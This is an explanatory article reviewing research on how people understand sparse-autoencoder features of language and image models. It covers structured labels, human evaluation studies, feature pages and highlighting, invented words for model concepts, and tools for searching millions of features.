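A vertical bar between two patterns means "or". A question mark after a pattern makes it optional, so `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

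A language model writes these labels much as it writes prose ones. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, receives a short definition of the notation, four worked examples and ten passages that activate the feature. Boggust and colleagues compared the results with prose labels from Neuronpedia's versions of EleutherAI's method and OpenAI's older one. The structured labels had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for EleutherAI's method and 55 for OpenAI's. For one feature, the long prose label begins "The presence of the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference", while the structured label is `[:symbol 54:]`.

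Structured labels were also more consistent, although two labels for the same feature still usually differed. The researchers generated five labels for each of five features in every layer of GPT-2 Small, using a different random sample of the feature's passages each time. Structured labels were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for OpenAI's method and 0% for EleutherAI's. More consistent labels would make it easier to remove duplicates from a catalogue. For example, two Gemma features that were both active on the word "Advertisement" had different prose labels, "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but the same structured label.

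The notation roughly matched EleutherAI's labels on clarity, but its purity scores were 0.12 to 0.19 lower in all three dictionaries tested. These results only partly support Boggust and colleagues' conclusion that the notation is as accurate as prose, so the case for it depends mainly on whether people find it easier to use.

### Twenty-four experts and twelve features

The participants were 24 people who worked with language models at the researchers' organisation. The researchers chose 12 features from GPT-2 Small, including simple ones that respond to a single word and complex ones that respond to a sequence. Each participant saw six of these features, three with structured labels and three with EleutherAI-style prose. For each label, the participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss. In total, they wrote 425 activating phrases and 143 near misses.

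The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss. If the phrases reached 8, 5 and 0 and the near miss reached 2, the score would be 8 − 2 = 6. A score near or below zero means the reader couldn't tell what would activate the feature from what wouldn't. The researchers used the highest of the three to avoid penalising people for quirks in how the model splits words into tokens, but this is lenient because it ignores two phrases that may have failed.

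People did as well or better with the structured labels on 9 of the 12 features. Each format had 72 readings across these features, so each feature's average comes from only about six people. The researchers say they wanted insight into how people interpret labels, not another measure of reliability. The individual answers are more informative than the 9-of-12 count.

One feature was active on forms of the phrase "expected to". Its prose label also said the phrase is "frequently used to indicate anticipation or prediction". One participant thought the feature required this meaning and offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, since nobody in that sentence is anticipating anything, but the sentence activated the feature strongly. The structured label, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, did not include the comment about usage, and participants who read it wrote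 phrases that activated the feature and near misses that didn't.

Another feature was active on times followed by "p.m.". Its prose label was "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". One reader took this to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", which the feature needed to be active. When the label was `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, every reader included "p.m.".

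Prose labels were substantially better for two features whose structured labels were correct but too short. One was active on days of the week, especially within full sentences. Readers of `[:field days of the week:]` often wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The prose label, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases that activated it more. The extra words helped here, and did harm with "expected to", because people assume every word in a label has a purpose.

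Designers can't tell from this comparison whether the notation's advantage comes from its form, its brevity, or both. All the prose came from the method with a median length of 139 characters. No participant saw a short plain label such as "any form of 'expect', followed by 'to'", which might have prevented the mistake just as well.

The researchers also chose only features for which both labels were accurate. Each had a detection score above 75%, and they then checked them by hand. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of format, but the results are little evidence of how well people would understand features from the weaker labels in an ordinary catalogue.

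### People without expert training

Most studies with ordinary participants concern image models, where people can judge an example at a glance. For *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker read a label, looked at 15 images, and selected the ones that contained the concept. A program then calculated how closely the selections matched the neuron's activations. The study covered 200 neurons from two models, with labels from five methods. For each label, two workers checked each of 90 images.

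Earlier studies had usually shown people only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which favours broad labels, as it does in automatic tests. Oikarinen and colleagues also included other images, which made the workers' mistakes more of a problem. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", workers answered wrongly about 13% of the time. If 10 out of 1,000 images contain a lizard, a worker with that error rate will find about 9 of them and wrongly select about 129 others.

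To correct for this, the researchers used Bayes' rule, which combines the workers' answers with a prior estimate of how common the concept is. If the concept is present in 1% of images and both workers select an image, the probability that the concept is really there is:

(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

Even when both workers said yes, the concept was more likely to be absent than present. Some mistakes were probably due to haste, since each set of 15 images paid six cents, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a few casual ratings to approve a label. The researchers also caution that crowd workers may favour simple labels over ones that need specialist knowledge.

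People can also overrate broad labels. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), 100 participants from the research platform Prolific rated labels for neurons in two image models. All had experience of paid AI evaluation tasks, though probably not of interpretability. One model had learned to tell bird species apart, and one labelling method described its neurons as "bird". Participants saw only the active region of each image, often just a head or a wing. They still gave the "bird" labels 3.22 out of 5 for precision, almost the same as the 3.27 for labels that named species, colours and body parts.

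The paper suggests two reasons. Many participants never saw a more specific label for comparison, and they could only judge a single-concept label as entirely right or entirely wrong. Participants did rate "bird" lower when asked whether the label helped to distinguish species (2.59 against 4.30). A catalogue that shows similar labels side by side might therefore make vague ones easier to spot than a page that shows one feature at a time.

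Naming a feature correctly is not enough to predict how strongly it will activate. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues studied this in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), using two features from a sparse autoencoder, one for tree branches and one for water. Participants looked at five images, each divided into 16 squares marked 0, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high activation, and described what the feature responded to. They then predicted the value of every square in ten new images. The task took 25 minutes on average for only two features. The researchers excluded people whose descriptions were missing or very vague, which left 16 participants.

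Most participants identified "branches" and "water", but they were much less successful at predicting activations. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and results for water varied widely between people. One participant could tell a 0 from a 1 but not a 1 from a 2. Seven people were right about all or nearly all of the six new images that did not activate the feature, and they tended to have written more detailed descriptions. A one-word label may be enough for someone to recognise a feature without making clear what does not activate it.

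Colin and colleagues ran a much larger study on Prolific and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. It covered features from six image models. Participants saw nine images that activated a feature strongly, heatmaps of where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some then clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new image. Others wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

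The click score takes account of how widely a feature's activation spreads across the image. Let p be the share of the image with weaker activation than the point clicked, and let m be the share with activation below the image's average. For a click on an above-average point, the score is:

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

If m is 0.6 and p is 0.9, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.875. A click on a point of average activation scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance, and a click on the strongest point scores 1. Median scores for the six models ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, so people without training could often predict where a feature would be active.

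Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, averaging 3.68 out of 5. But DINOv2 had the lowest click score of the six models, and people's descriptions of its features agreed with one another least. Across the study, confidence correlated only weakly (0.34) with how well a description matched the images. Asking users whether a label makes sense is therefore a weak substitute for testing what they can predict.

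People did much better with models whose features respond to small, well-defined parts of an image, such as an object part or a texture, than with models whose features spread over the whole scene. The rank correlation between this property and the click score was 0.91, but the comparison covered only six models. How well a model performed at tasks such as classifying images did not predict how well people understood its features.

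### Do automatic scores agree with people?

Testing labels on people is slow, so researchers need to know whether automatic scores can replace those tests. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing scores matched people's ratings fairly well, and later studies report comparable agreement for other scores. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way of training sparse autoencoders, had three annotators with high-school-level English do the same task as GPT-5 mini on 30 features from Gemma 2 2B. Each annotator made 450 predictions about whether a feature would be active. GPT-5 mini's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is more useful because easy cases can raise the match rate.

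Experts also tend to agree with automatic scores when they judge whether a label is plausible. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated labels for 40 features without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings. With both kinds of score converted to pass or fail, one researcher agreed with the automatic result on 38 features and the other on 37. But a plausible label, such as the prose label for "expected to", can still mislead someone who has to act on it.

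The evidence is thinner for vision. Chiaburu and colleagues compared people's predictions with those of Google's Gemma model and found a correlation of 0.62 between the two sets of scores for individual images. The comparison used only 14 images, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

Oikarinen and colleagues had far more data and asked a slightly different question, which was whether the same labelling method comes out best with people and on automatic scores. It did for both models they tested. For one model, all five methods came in the same order. For the other, the method in fourth place on the automatic score came second with people, though the gaps were small. These human rankings use only the workers' answers and a fixed prior. When the prior comes instead from SigLIP, the image-and-text model behind the automatic score, the two orders match more closely,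 partly because both then depend on SigLIP.

Automatic scores are reasonably good at ranking labels but less reliable as a guide to how much a person will understand, because a model may be able to use a label that a person finds unclear. In the study of branches and water, Gemma's predictions had correlations of 0.66 and 0.88 with the real activations, well above the human averages for both features, even though Gemma worked from written captions instead of the images. In the semantic regex study, people misread some of the labels for the 12 features, although both labels for each feature had passed an automatic test.

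Models can also pick up clues that have nothing to do with the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes a fuzzing test stored on Neuronpedia in which all twenty active passages are 17 tokens long and have their strongest activation on the ninth token. In the five inactive passages, a program chose where to put the marks. A scorer could therefore use the position of the marks to guess which passages are active. Chen found higher simulation scores on stored passages than on more natural stretches of text for 44 of 49 features, though the two sets also differed in length and content. A further test did not show that such clues change which features score best. This suggests that the scores are more reliable for comparing features than for judging any one label.

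### Notation or plain words

An earlier objection to structured labels was that people would need "specialized training" to read them. Boggust and colleagues reply that their participants generally used the notation correctly after a short description and one example, and asked more questions about the prose labels than about the structured ones. This is good evidence that experts can learn the notation quickly. But the participants worked with language models, so many had probably seen regular expressions before, and the survey repeated the definitions beneath the questions. Someone using a writing tool to edit a letter would have less reason to study the definitions.

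La Rosa and Gilpin are more doubtful about lay readers. Their labels join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, as in "((Cat AND White) OR Dog)", and they consider the complexity of such formulas a limitation because fewer people can judge them. They made the task easier by asking participants how many of a label's concepts fitted the images. Some participants still wanted more guidance, partly because the images were noisy and some cases were unclear. The study therefore doesn't establish whether people without training can follow a formula's logic.

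Labels in a precise notation can also be unclear. The label `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that is active on the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, but a reader could reasonably expect it to respond to "guitarist". The rules don't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` includes "Fruit" with a capital, and the explainer sometimes treats "fruit" and "Fruit" as the same and sometimes lists both. When a feature responds to many unrelated things, its label can become a long string of alternatives that even an expert would struggle to interpret.

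For end users, a sensible compromise would be to store the structured label and display a plain translation. The notation has so few components that a program could translate most labels with fixed templates. `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` would become "a time followed by 'p.m.'", and `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` would become "any form of 'expect', followed by 'to'". The catalogue would keep the consistency that helps it find duplicates, and readers would get a short label without learning any symbols. Translation would not solve the problem with "days of the week", because the translated label would be just as terse, but an example sentence beside the label might solve it.

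## Showing a feature through examples, highlighted text, pictures and new words

The labels for "expected to" and "days of the week" misled people because people had only a few words to go on. An interface can also show people where a feature is active, or how it changes a picture, and let them work out the pattern. Researchers already rely on such evidence. The label takes up only a small part of a feature's page on Neuronpedia, and most of the rest is evidence that visitors can judge for themselves.

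### The parts of a feature page

Neuronpedia's home page lists the main parts of a feature page as top activations, top logits, activation density and live testing. The site's own guide, *SAE Features*, describes the page as "a little overwhelming at first". The table shows parts of the pages for two features about ships. The second feature comes from a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B.

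| | First ship feature | Second ship feature |
|---|---|---|
| Labels (two of three) | "terms related to maritime shipping and vessel classification"; "ships and sailing history" | "terms related to ships and maritime activities"; "ships and shipping" |
| Positive logits | ship, boat, sailing, boats, ships, nautical | Ship, SHIP, ships, a ship emoji, container |
| Negative logits | ANTLR, kmäler, NSCoder, Crunchy | alui, ourable, extraction |
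| Activation density | 0.557% | 0.237% |

Anyone can read the labels, but the positive logits distinguish the two features better. A logit is the score a model computes for each possible next token, and this list contains the tokens whose scores the feature raises most. The first feature raises the scores of "sailing", "nautical" and "sailors", and the second raises those of "ship" in every capitalisation and "container". Someone writing a story about a voyage would probably want the first. The labels barely show this difference. An end user could read the list without help if it had a plainer heading, such as "makes these words more likely", although it shows only the feature's effect on single words, not on a whole paragraph.

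The negative logits are much less useful. On the first page of Neuronpedia's pair, they include programming terms and the town of Allentown, which have no obvious connection with ships or with one another. Their scores are also weak, around −0.5 compared with 1.63 for "ship". A page for end users could leave this list out.

Activation density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. A density of 0.557% means about one token in 180, though "fairly rare" would be enough for most people. Feature pages usually also have a histogram, a bar chart of how often the feature reaches each strength. It shows whether an activation of 5 is weak or strong for that feature, but a designer could build that information into a slider's scale and leave out the chart. Nobody outside research needs the configuration panel, where Neuronpedia gives the second feature's location in the model as "blocks.18.hook_resid_post".

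The example passages, with the active words in colour, are the easiest part to understand. But the strongest examples can leave out a feature's other uses, as they did with "buff", so a page for end users should also include some weaker ones.

The live test box is probably the most valuable part for an end user. A visitor types any text and sees how strongly the feature responds. People can try their own near misses, as researchers did when they tested the semantic regexes. The feature for "under someone's belt" was labeled "belt". Anyone who typed "a brown leather belt" into the box could have found the mistake in seconds.

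### Highlighting the reader's own text

Highlighting applies the same idea to a whole document. A program reads one feature's activation at each token and colours the token more strongly where the activation is higher. If the feature's highest recorded activation is 40, the program might colour a token with an activation of 30 at three quarters of full intensity.

Lee made a version of this with Prism. A screenshot in his essay *Synthesizer for thought* (2024) shows the opening of *Moby-Dick* in a reading tool, with feature 13188 selected. The feature's label, "Water-related and Natural Environment Context", is vague, but the yellow highlighting makes it clearer by marking sentences about sailing, the ocean and Manhattan's waterfront. Prism is suited to highlighting whole sentences because its activations cover whole sentences, while dictionaries for ordinary language models could highlight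 individual words.

The essay also proposes designs that go further. In one, a reader with thousands of books turns on filters such as "mention of geopolitical conflict" and zooms in on the coloured areas instead of scrolling through a list of search results. Another is based on the spectrogram, a picture of how strong each pitch is over the course of a recording. A reader would swipe in from the edge of a phone screen to reveal a narrow strip beside the story. Each column of the strip would follow one quality, such as sentiment or narrative tension, from the first page to the last. Touching a column would show the quality's name and the passages where it is strongest.

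Lee offers these as ideas and reports no tests with readers. The strip would also fit only a few columns, so somebody would first have to choose a handful of features out of thousands. A spectrogram of sound doesn't have this problem, because pitches have a natural order and neighbouring ones can share a column.

### Highlights that go missing

When part of a highlighted document is blank, it is hard to tell whether the passage has nothing to do with the sea or the feature missed it. A measurement called sensitivity captures how often features miss things. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines it as the probability that a feature is active on text similar to its own examples.

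To estimate a feature's sensitivity, researchers collected 15 short passages in which it was active: the ten that activated it most strongly and five from across its activation range. GPT-4.1-mini read these passages and wrote ten similar ones. For a feature about watermelons, the passages mention a sorbet recipe, a craving during pregnancy and an eating competition. The researchers then ran the new texts through the model that contained the feature. Sensitivity was the share of new texts in which the feature was active, so seven out of ten gave 0.7. They did not show GPT-4.1-mini the feature's label, because in early trials labels had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Inspecting samples suggested that some labels were too general.

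Most features had high sensitivity, including in the dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. But some features with good labels had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active in half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 in a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. It was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of a million.

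In a long document, that difference matters more than it may seem. Suppose a contract has 20 clauses about confidentiality, and a confidentiality feature has a 0.93 chance of marking each one, independently of the others. The chance that it marks all 20 is 0.93²⁰, or about 23%. With a sensitivity of 0.86, it falls to about 5%. Missing a few sentences does little harm to someone skimming a novel for scenes at sea, but a lawyer who relied on the highlighting would probably overlook a clause.

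Highlighting may miss passages because of feature absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one on some text. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on a passage about algebra because the dictionary has a separate algebra feature. If this is the cause, highlighting a group of related features in one colour should catch many of the missed passages. Tian and colleagues suggest studying such groups but did not test them. Using a smaller dictionary for highlighting might also help.

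These averages exclude features that were too rare to test and features that stopped responding when a program shortened their own examples. This removed 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the million-feature ones, so the sensitivity of most features in the largest dictionaries is unknown. The researchers also checked that the features, not the new texts, were at fault. Annotators, including one of the researchers, rated 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature alongside passages that had activated it, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the new texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it.

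### Photographs and synthetic pictures

People can take in a picture faster than a paragraph. For image models, a program can also create an example with no close equivalent in text, by gradually changing a picture's pixels to activate one part of the model as strongly as possible. In principle, this synthetic picture contains only what that part responds to, whereas a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the part responds to the bird or the branch.

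In practice, photographs explain features better than synthetic pictures do. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) describes a controlled comparison using a convolutional network, an older type of image model. Participants saw either synthetic pictures or photographs that strongly activated one unit of the network, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. With photographs they were right 92% of the time, more often than with synthetic pictures, and they were also faster and more confident. Photographs worked better for both experts and lay people, even when participants saw only one example. Colin and colleagues later found a flaw in much the same kind of task, so 92% may overstate how well people understood the units. The flaw affects the comparison less, since both groups did the same task.

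In a study by Zimmermann and Borowski (2021), *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, synthetic pictures helped people judge which part of an image causes a unit's response about as much as simpler kinds of example did. Participants saw an image with a square covering it in two different positions and decided which position would change the unit's activation more. They were right 68% of the time with synthetic pictures and 60% with no pictures.

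Both experiments predate sparse autoencoders for image models, and the units they tested may have been more polysemantic than today's features. Later work doesn't settle the matter. Colin and colleagues showed participants photographs, heatmaps and a synthetic picture together, so we can't tell from the scores which of these helped. For now, a catalogue of image features should lead with photographs. Heatmaps and synthetic pictures can both show whether a feature responds to the bird or the branch, but a heatmap takes less compute to make.

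### Feature icons

A photograph shows what activates a feature, but a user adjusting a slider wants to know what the feature will add. Feature icons, which Lee's essay also discusses, are pictures of that effect. Every icon starts from the same nearly blank template, a white ball floating above a plain surface. A program turns up one feature, and an image generator draws the result. One icon shows hands holding the ball, another replaces the ball with an American robin, and a third shows three balls in a row. Because the template is shared, differences between icons come mostly from the features, and a user can scan a page of them quickly.

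The inventor of the icons made them for a dictionary with about 58,000 features that were active on at least one of 1.4 million images. Each icon used a strength 7.5 times the highest in those images, so it exaggerates a slider's normal effect. A reviewer judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen icons clearly displayed the feature. The reviewer rated 63% of a sample of written labels as good or great, although the model that wrote them had also seen the icons. The two ratings used different standards, and recognising a feature when you already know what to look for is easier than naming it from the icon alone.

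Some icons hardly differed from the template. Most of these belonged to features that were pointless to adjust, such as traces of image compression, so a catalogue could hide features whose icons are nearly unchanged. Text has no template as neutral as a white ball. A designer could show a stock sentence before and after an adjustment, but readers would have to compare the two versions word by word.

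### Patterns that have no word

Lee compared browsing the icons to "inventing a new kind of word", because they could stand for visual patterns that have no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing actual words, on the premise that people and models divide the world into different concepts. If a researcher finds a part of a model that responds to positive reviews and names it "sentiment", people will assume that it matches the human concept. An unfamiliar name would remind them to look for differences.

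A new word also saves effort. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. People can also combine words, as in "houseboat". The most useful words are specific enough to be informative but general enough to reuse.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely accept that a longer description can cover anything our existing vocabulary has no word for, but they argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. That is a good reason to create new words for researchers who discuss the same concept every day, but a weaker one for someone who needs a feature once, to fix one paragraph, and would rather read two sentences than learn a word.

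So far, the learners in most of the experiments have been models. Researchers add a new token to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. Everything else in the model stays the same. In the notation of the paper, where w is the new word and E_w its embedding, training looks for:

min over E_w of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

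Here x is a prompt containing the word, such as "Give me a w answer", y_c is a response that has the desired quality, and y_r is one that lacks it. The loss L falls as the model learns to favour y_c over y_r. After training, users can put the word in ordinary sentences, and without it the model behaves exactly as it did before.

In one test, Google's Gemma had to guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9. It mostly guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 attempts. Random guesses would have a 69% chance after ten attempts. A new word for "diverse" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

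A larger set of experiments followed eight months later. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven qualities, including flattery, brevity and wrong answers, on Gemma 3 4B. They measured how much of the gap each word closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

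Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. Using the word closed 98% of that gap, which implies answers of about two sentences. The average across all seven words was 92%, but the word for long answers closed only 36% of its gap.

The model could also describe some of its new words without any training on descriptions. It explained the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such explanations, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the word. A second model's summaries of the explanations closed 83% of the gap on average. Designers could also get labels this way, by training a word on texts that share a feature and then asking the model what the word means.

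But a description that works on a model can be useless to a person. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of its new word for single-sentence answers, one of the synonyms it gave was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*. An English speaker wouldn't guess that it means "brief", but it would do well in a test where the reader is another model. Programs and a judging model produced all the scores in these experiments, so although the results show that models can learn new words from people, they don't show whether people can learn new concepts from models.

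### Teaching chess grandmasters without labels

The best evidence that people can do so comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. They treated each concept as a direction in its latent space, much like a feature, but found the directions without a sparse autoencoder. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had considered. They then searched for the direction v with the smallest total size, ‖v‖₁, for which:

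v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along an inferior one. A direction that meets this condition may capture a reason for AlphaZero's choice. Where the reason was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

The researchers first tested whether they could teach the concept behind each resulting direction to an early version of AlphaZero, which usually chose a different move from the final version. They trained the early version on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on new ones. They discarded the 97.6% of candidates that it could not learn, and then 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for them as well as AlphaZero's games could.

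Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They solved four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and tried four new puzzles on the same concepts. At no point did they see a label. These are the numbers of puzzles for which they found AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
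| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

One of the concepts shows why labels would have been difficult to write. In a puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke an enemy pawn into moving, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached at once. The grandmaster moved the bishop there directly. But the pawn's move weakens the enemy king, which allows AlphaZero to give up its queen a few moves later for long-term gain. Chess players already have names for provoking a weakness and for sacrificing a queen, but the combination and when to use it were new. Schut and colleagues say such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them.

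The study is small, and the improvement has other possible explanations. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general rather than for a particular idea. When the researchers taught an early version of AlphaZero, they ruled out a general benefit by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

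### The cost of a new vocabulary

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they are some of the best players in the world, and they made only partial progress on each concept after long analysis of eight puzzles and four solutions. They were also unusually well prepared. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim stress that a new concept has to lie just beyond what the learner already understands, and people using a public catalogue will differ in what they already know. Each chess puzzle also had a correct answer, at least by AlphaZero's standards, so the players could learn by checking their own answers against it, but a feature for an unnamed quality of prose offers no such feedback.

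New words may also stop working when the model changes. An embedding is specific to one model and a feature to one dictionary, so a company that replaces its model every few months would have to retrain its words each time and check that they still meant the same thing. The unexpected effect of "lack" did carry over from Gemma to Gemini, but "lack" is an ordinary English word.

For most features, then, a rough label with a few examples and a test box is better than a new word. Coining a word makes sense when a group of people will use the same feature repeatedly. For example, an illustration studio might name a style of lighting that its artists can recognise but not describe. Musicians already do something similar. Lee's essay describes a website where owners of a small synthesizer share sounds that anyone can play, under names that don't describe them, such as "Burgermaker420".

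## Finding one feature among millions by search, ranking and selection

A user who spent ten seconds on each feature, long enough to read its label and glance at an example, would need about 116 days without a break to look through a million features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary of 34 million features for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, which would take nearly eleven years. An interface therefore has to select a few dozen features to show the user, and the main difficulty is choosing the right ones.

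### Searching labels by meaning

A keyword search for "boats" will miss a feature with the label "maritime vessels". Semantic search avoids this by using an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program embeds every label in advance. When a user types a query, the program embeds that too and returns the labels whose lists point in most nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

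cos(q, l) = (q · l) / (‖q‖ ‖l‖)

Here q is the query's list, l is the label's list, the dot means multiplying and adding up as before, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "boats" at (0.8, 0.6), "maritime vessels" at (0.6, 0.8) and "tax law" at (−0.6, 0.8). "Boats" would then have a similarity of 0.96 to "maritime vessels" and 0 to "tax law". Neuronpedia offers this kind of search for about 50 million features and other directions.

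The method compares the query only with labels, so someone searching for idioms about experience, for example, would miss the feature with the misleading label "belt".

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, suggests how often labels lead to the wrong feature. The researchers took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2 and had a language model write passages with and without each concept. They then measured the probability that a feature would give a higher reading on a passage with the concept than on one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The features with those labels averaged 0.695. The researchers also used 144 example passages per concept, instead of the labels, to find the feature in the same dictionary that detected it best. Those features averaged 0.917 on new passages. The concepts were the labels themselves, so even a search engine that matched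 labels perfectly would have returned the weaker features.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem. A Neuronpedia search for "looking for information" could return a feature labeled "inquiries about searching and exploring various places or meanings". Just below it might be a second feature from the same dictionary, labeled "phrases related to the action of searching or discovering information", and a third from the next layer, labeled "keywords related to search functionality and ease of use". A user couldn't choose between these from the labels alone. But the ten tokens that the first feature promotes most are all forms of "search", while the second promotes fragments of code such as "DOMNode" and has no activating text listed on its page. Showing a few promoted words beside each result would be enough to rule out the second feature.

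Some duplicates come from searching several layers at once, because nearby layers have highly similar dictionaries, as Paulo and colleagues found. An interface could group features that respond to the same passages and show one from each group. Otherwise ten versions of one idea might fill the first page of results.

### ConceptViz

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is a research tool built around semantic search. It covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer, or about 426,000 features in total. The three steps in its workflow are identification, interpretation and validation.

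Identification means choosing a layer. The program finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 labels closest to the query, ranks the layers by how many labels they contribute to each set, and averages each layer's three ranks. A layer that came first for the top 10 and fourth for the other two would have an average rank of 3. GPT-4o also suggests better queries. In one demonstration, when a user typed "plant", it suggested "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". This matched more labels, perhaps partly because it was as wordy as the labels themselves.

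In the interpretation step, the user browses a map of the chosen layer's labels, opens a feature and checks its label against real text. The program ranks sample passages twice, once by how strongly they activate the feature and once by how similar they are to the label. If the label is good, the two rankings should roughly agree. A passage with high activation and low similarity may reveal something the label leaves out. In the demonstration, the user opened a feature labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics" and found such a passage about a factory.

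Users validate a feature by typing in new text to see whether it responds, then turning it up or down to see what the model writes. When the plant feature was turned up, the model continued a sentence about a beautiful garden with more botanical words. In a second demonstration, a user looking for a superhero feature found two promising ones. The user tested names and found that one feature responded to Harry Potter and similar franchises but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that this feature was about entertainment franchises and that the other was closer to heroes in general.

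Twelve students tried the system. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a subject of their choice. Their average ratings on ten questions ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, with ease of learning rated lowest. Li and colleagues don't report how many students found a suitable feature or how long it took, and nobody used a simpler tool for comparison. All twelve studied computer science, had taken part in language-model research and already knew something about sparse autoencoders. Their ratings are good evidence that people with this background like the workflow, but very little evidence about anyone else. The researchers acknowledge that novices may have difficulties the study didn't reveal.

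### Searching with examples

A program can also find features without using labels. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, distinguishes finding the concept that matches a given feature from finding the features that match a given concept. Automatic labelling does the first, but a user with a task needs the second.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) describes a simple way to find features linked to a desired quality. A program runs texts with and without that quality through the model and counts how often each feature is active in each set. Suppose someone wants a wistful tone and has 20 wistful paragraphs and 20 plain ones. A feature active in 18 of the wistful paragraphs and 3 of the plain ones scores 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. A feature active in all 40 scores 0, however strongly it activates. Few people have 40 such paragraphs to hand, but a language model could write them from a one-line request.

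If the examples come from a collection that people have tagged, the score also has to account for how common each tag is. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) matches features to tags by applying this correction to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. Suppose a feature is active on 80% of the texts with a tag and 5% of the texts without it. Its F1 score is 0.86 if half the texts have the tag, but only 0.24 if one in a hundred does, even though the feature responds the same way in both cases. Without the correction, features for common topics would look better than equally good features for rare ones.

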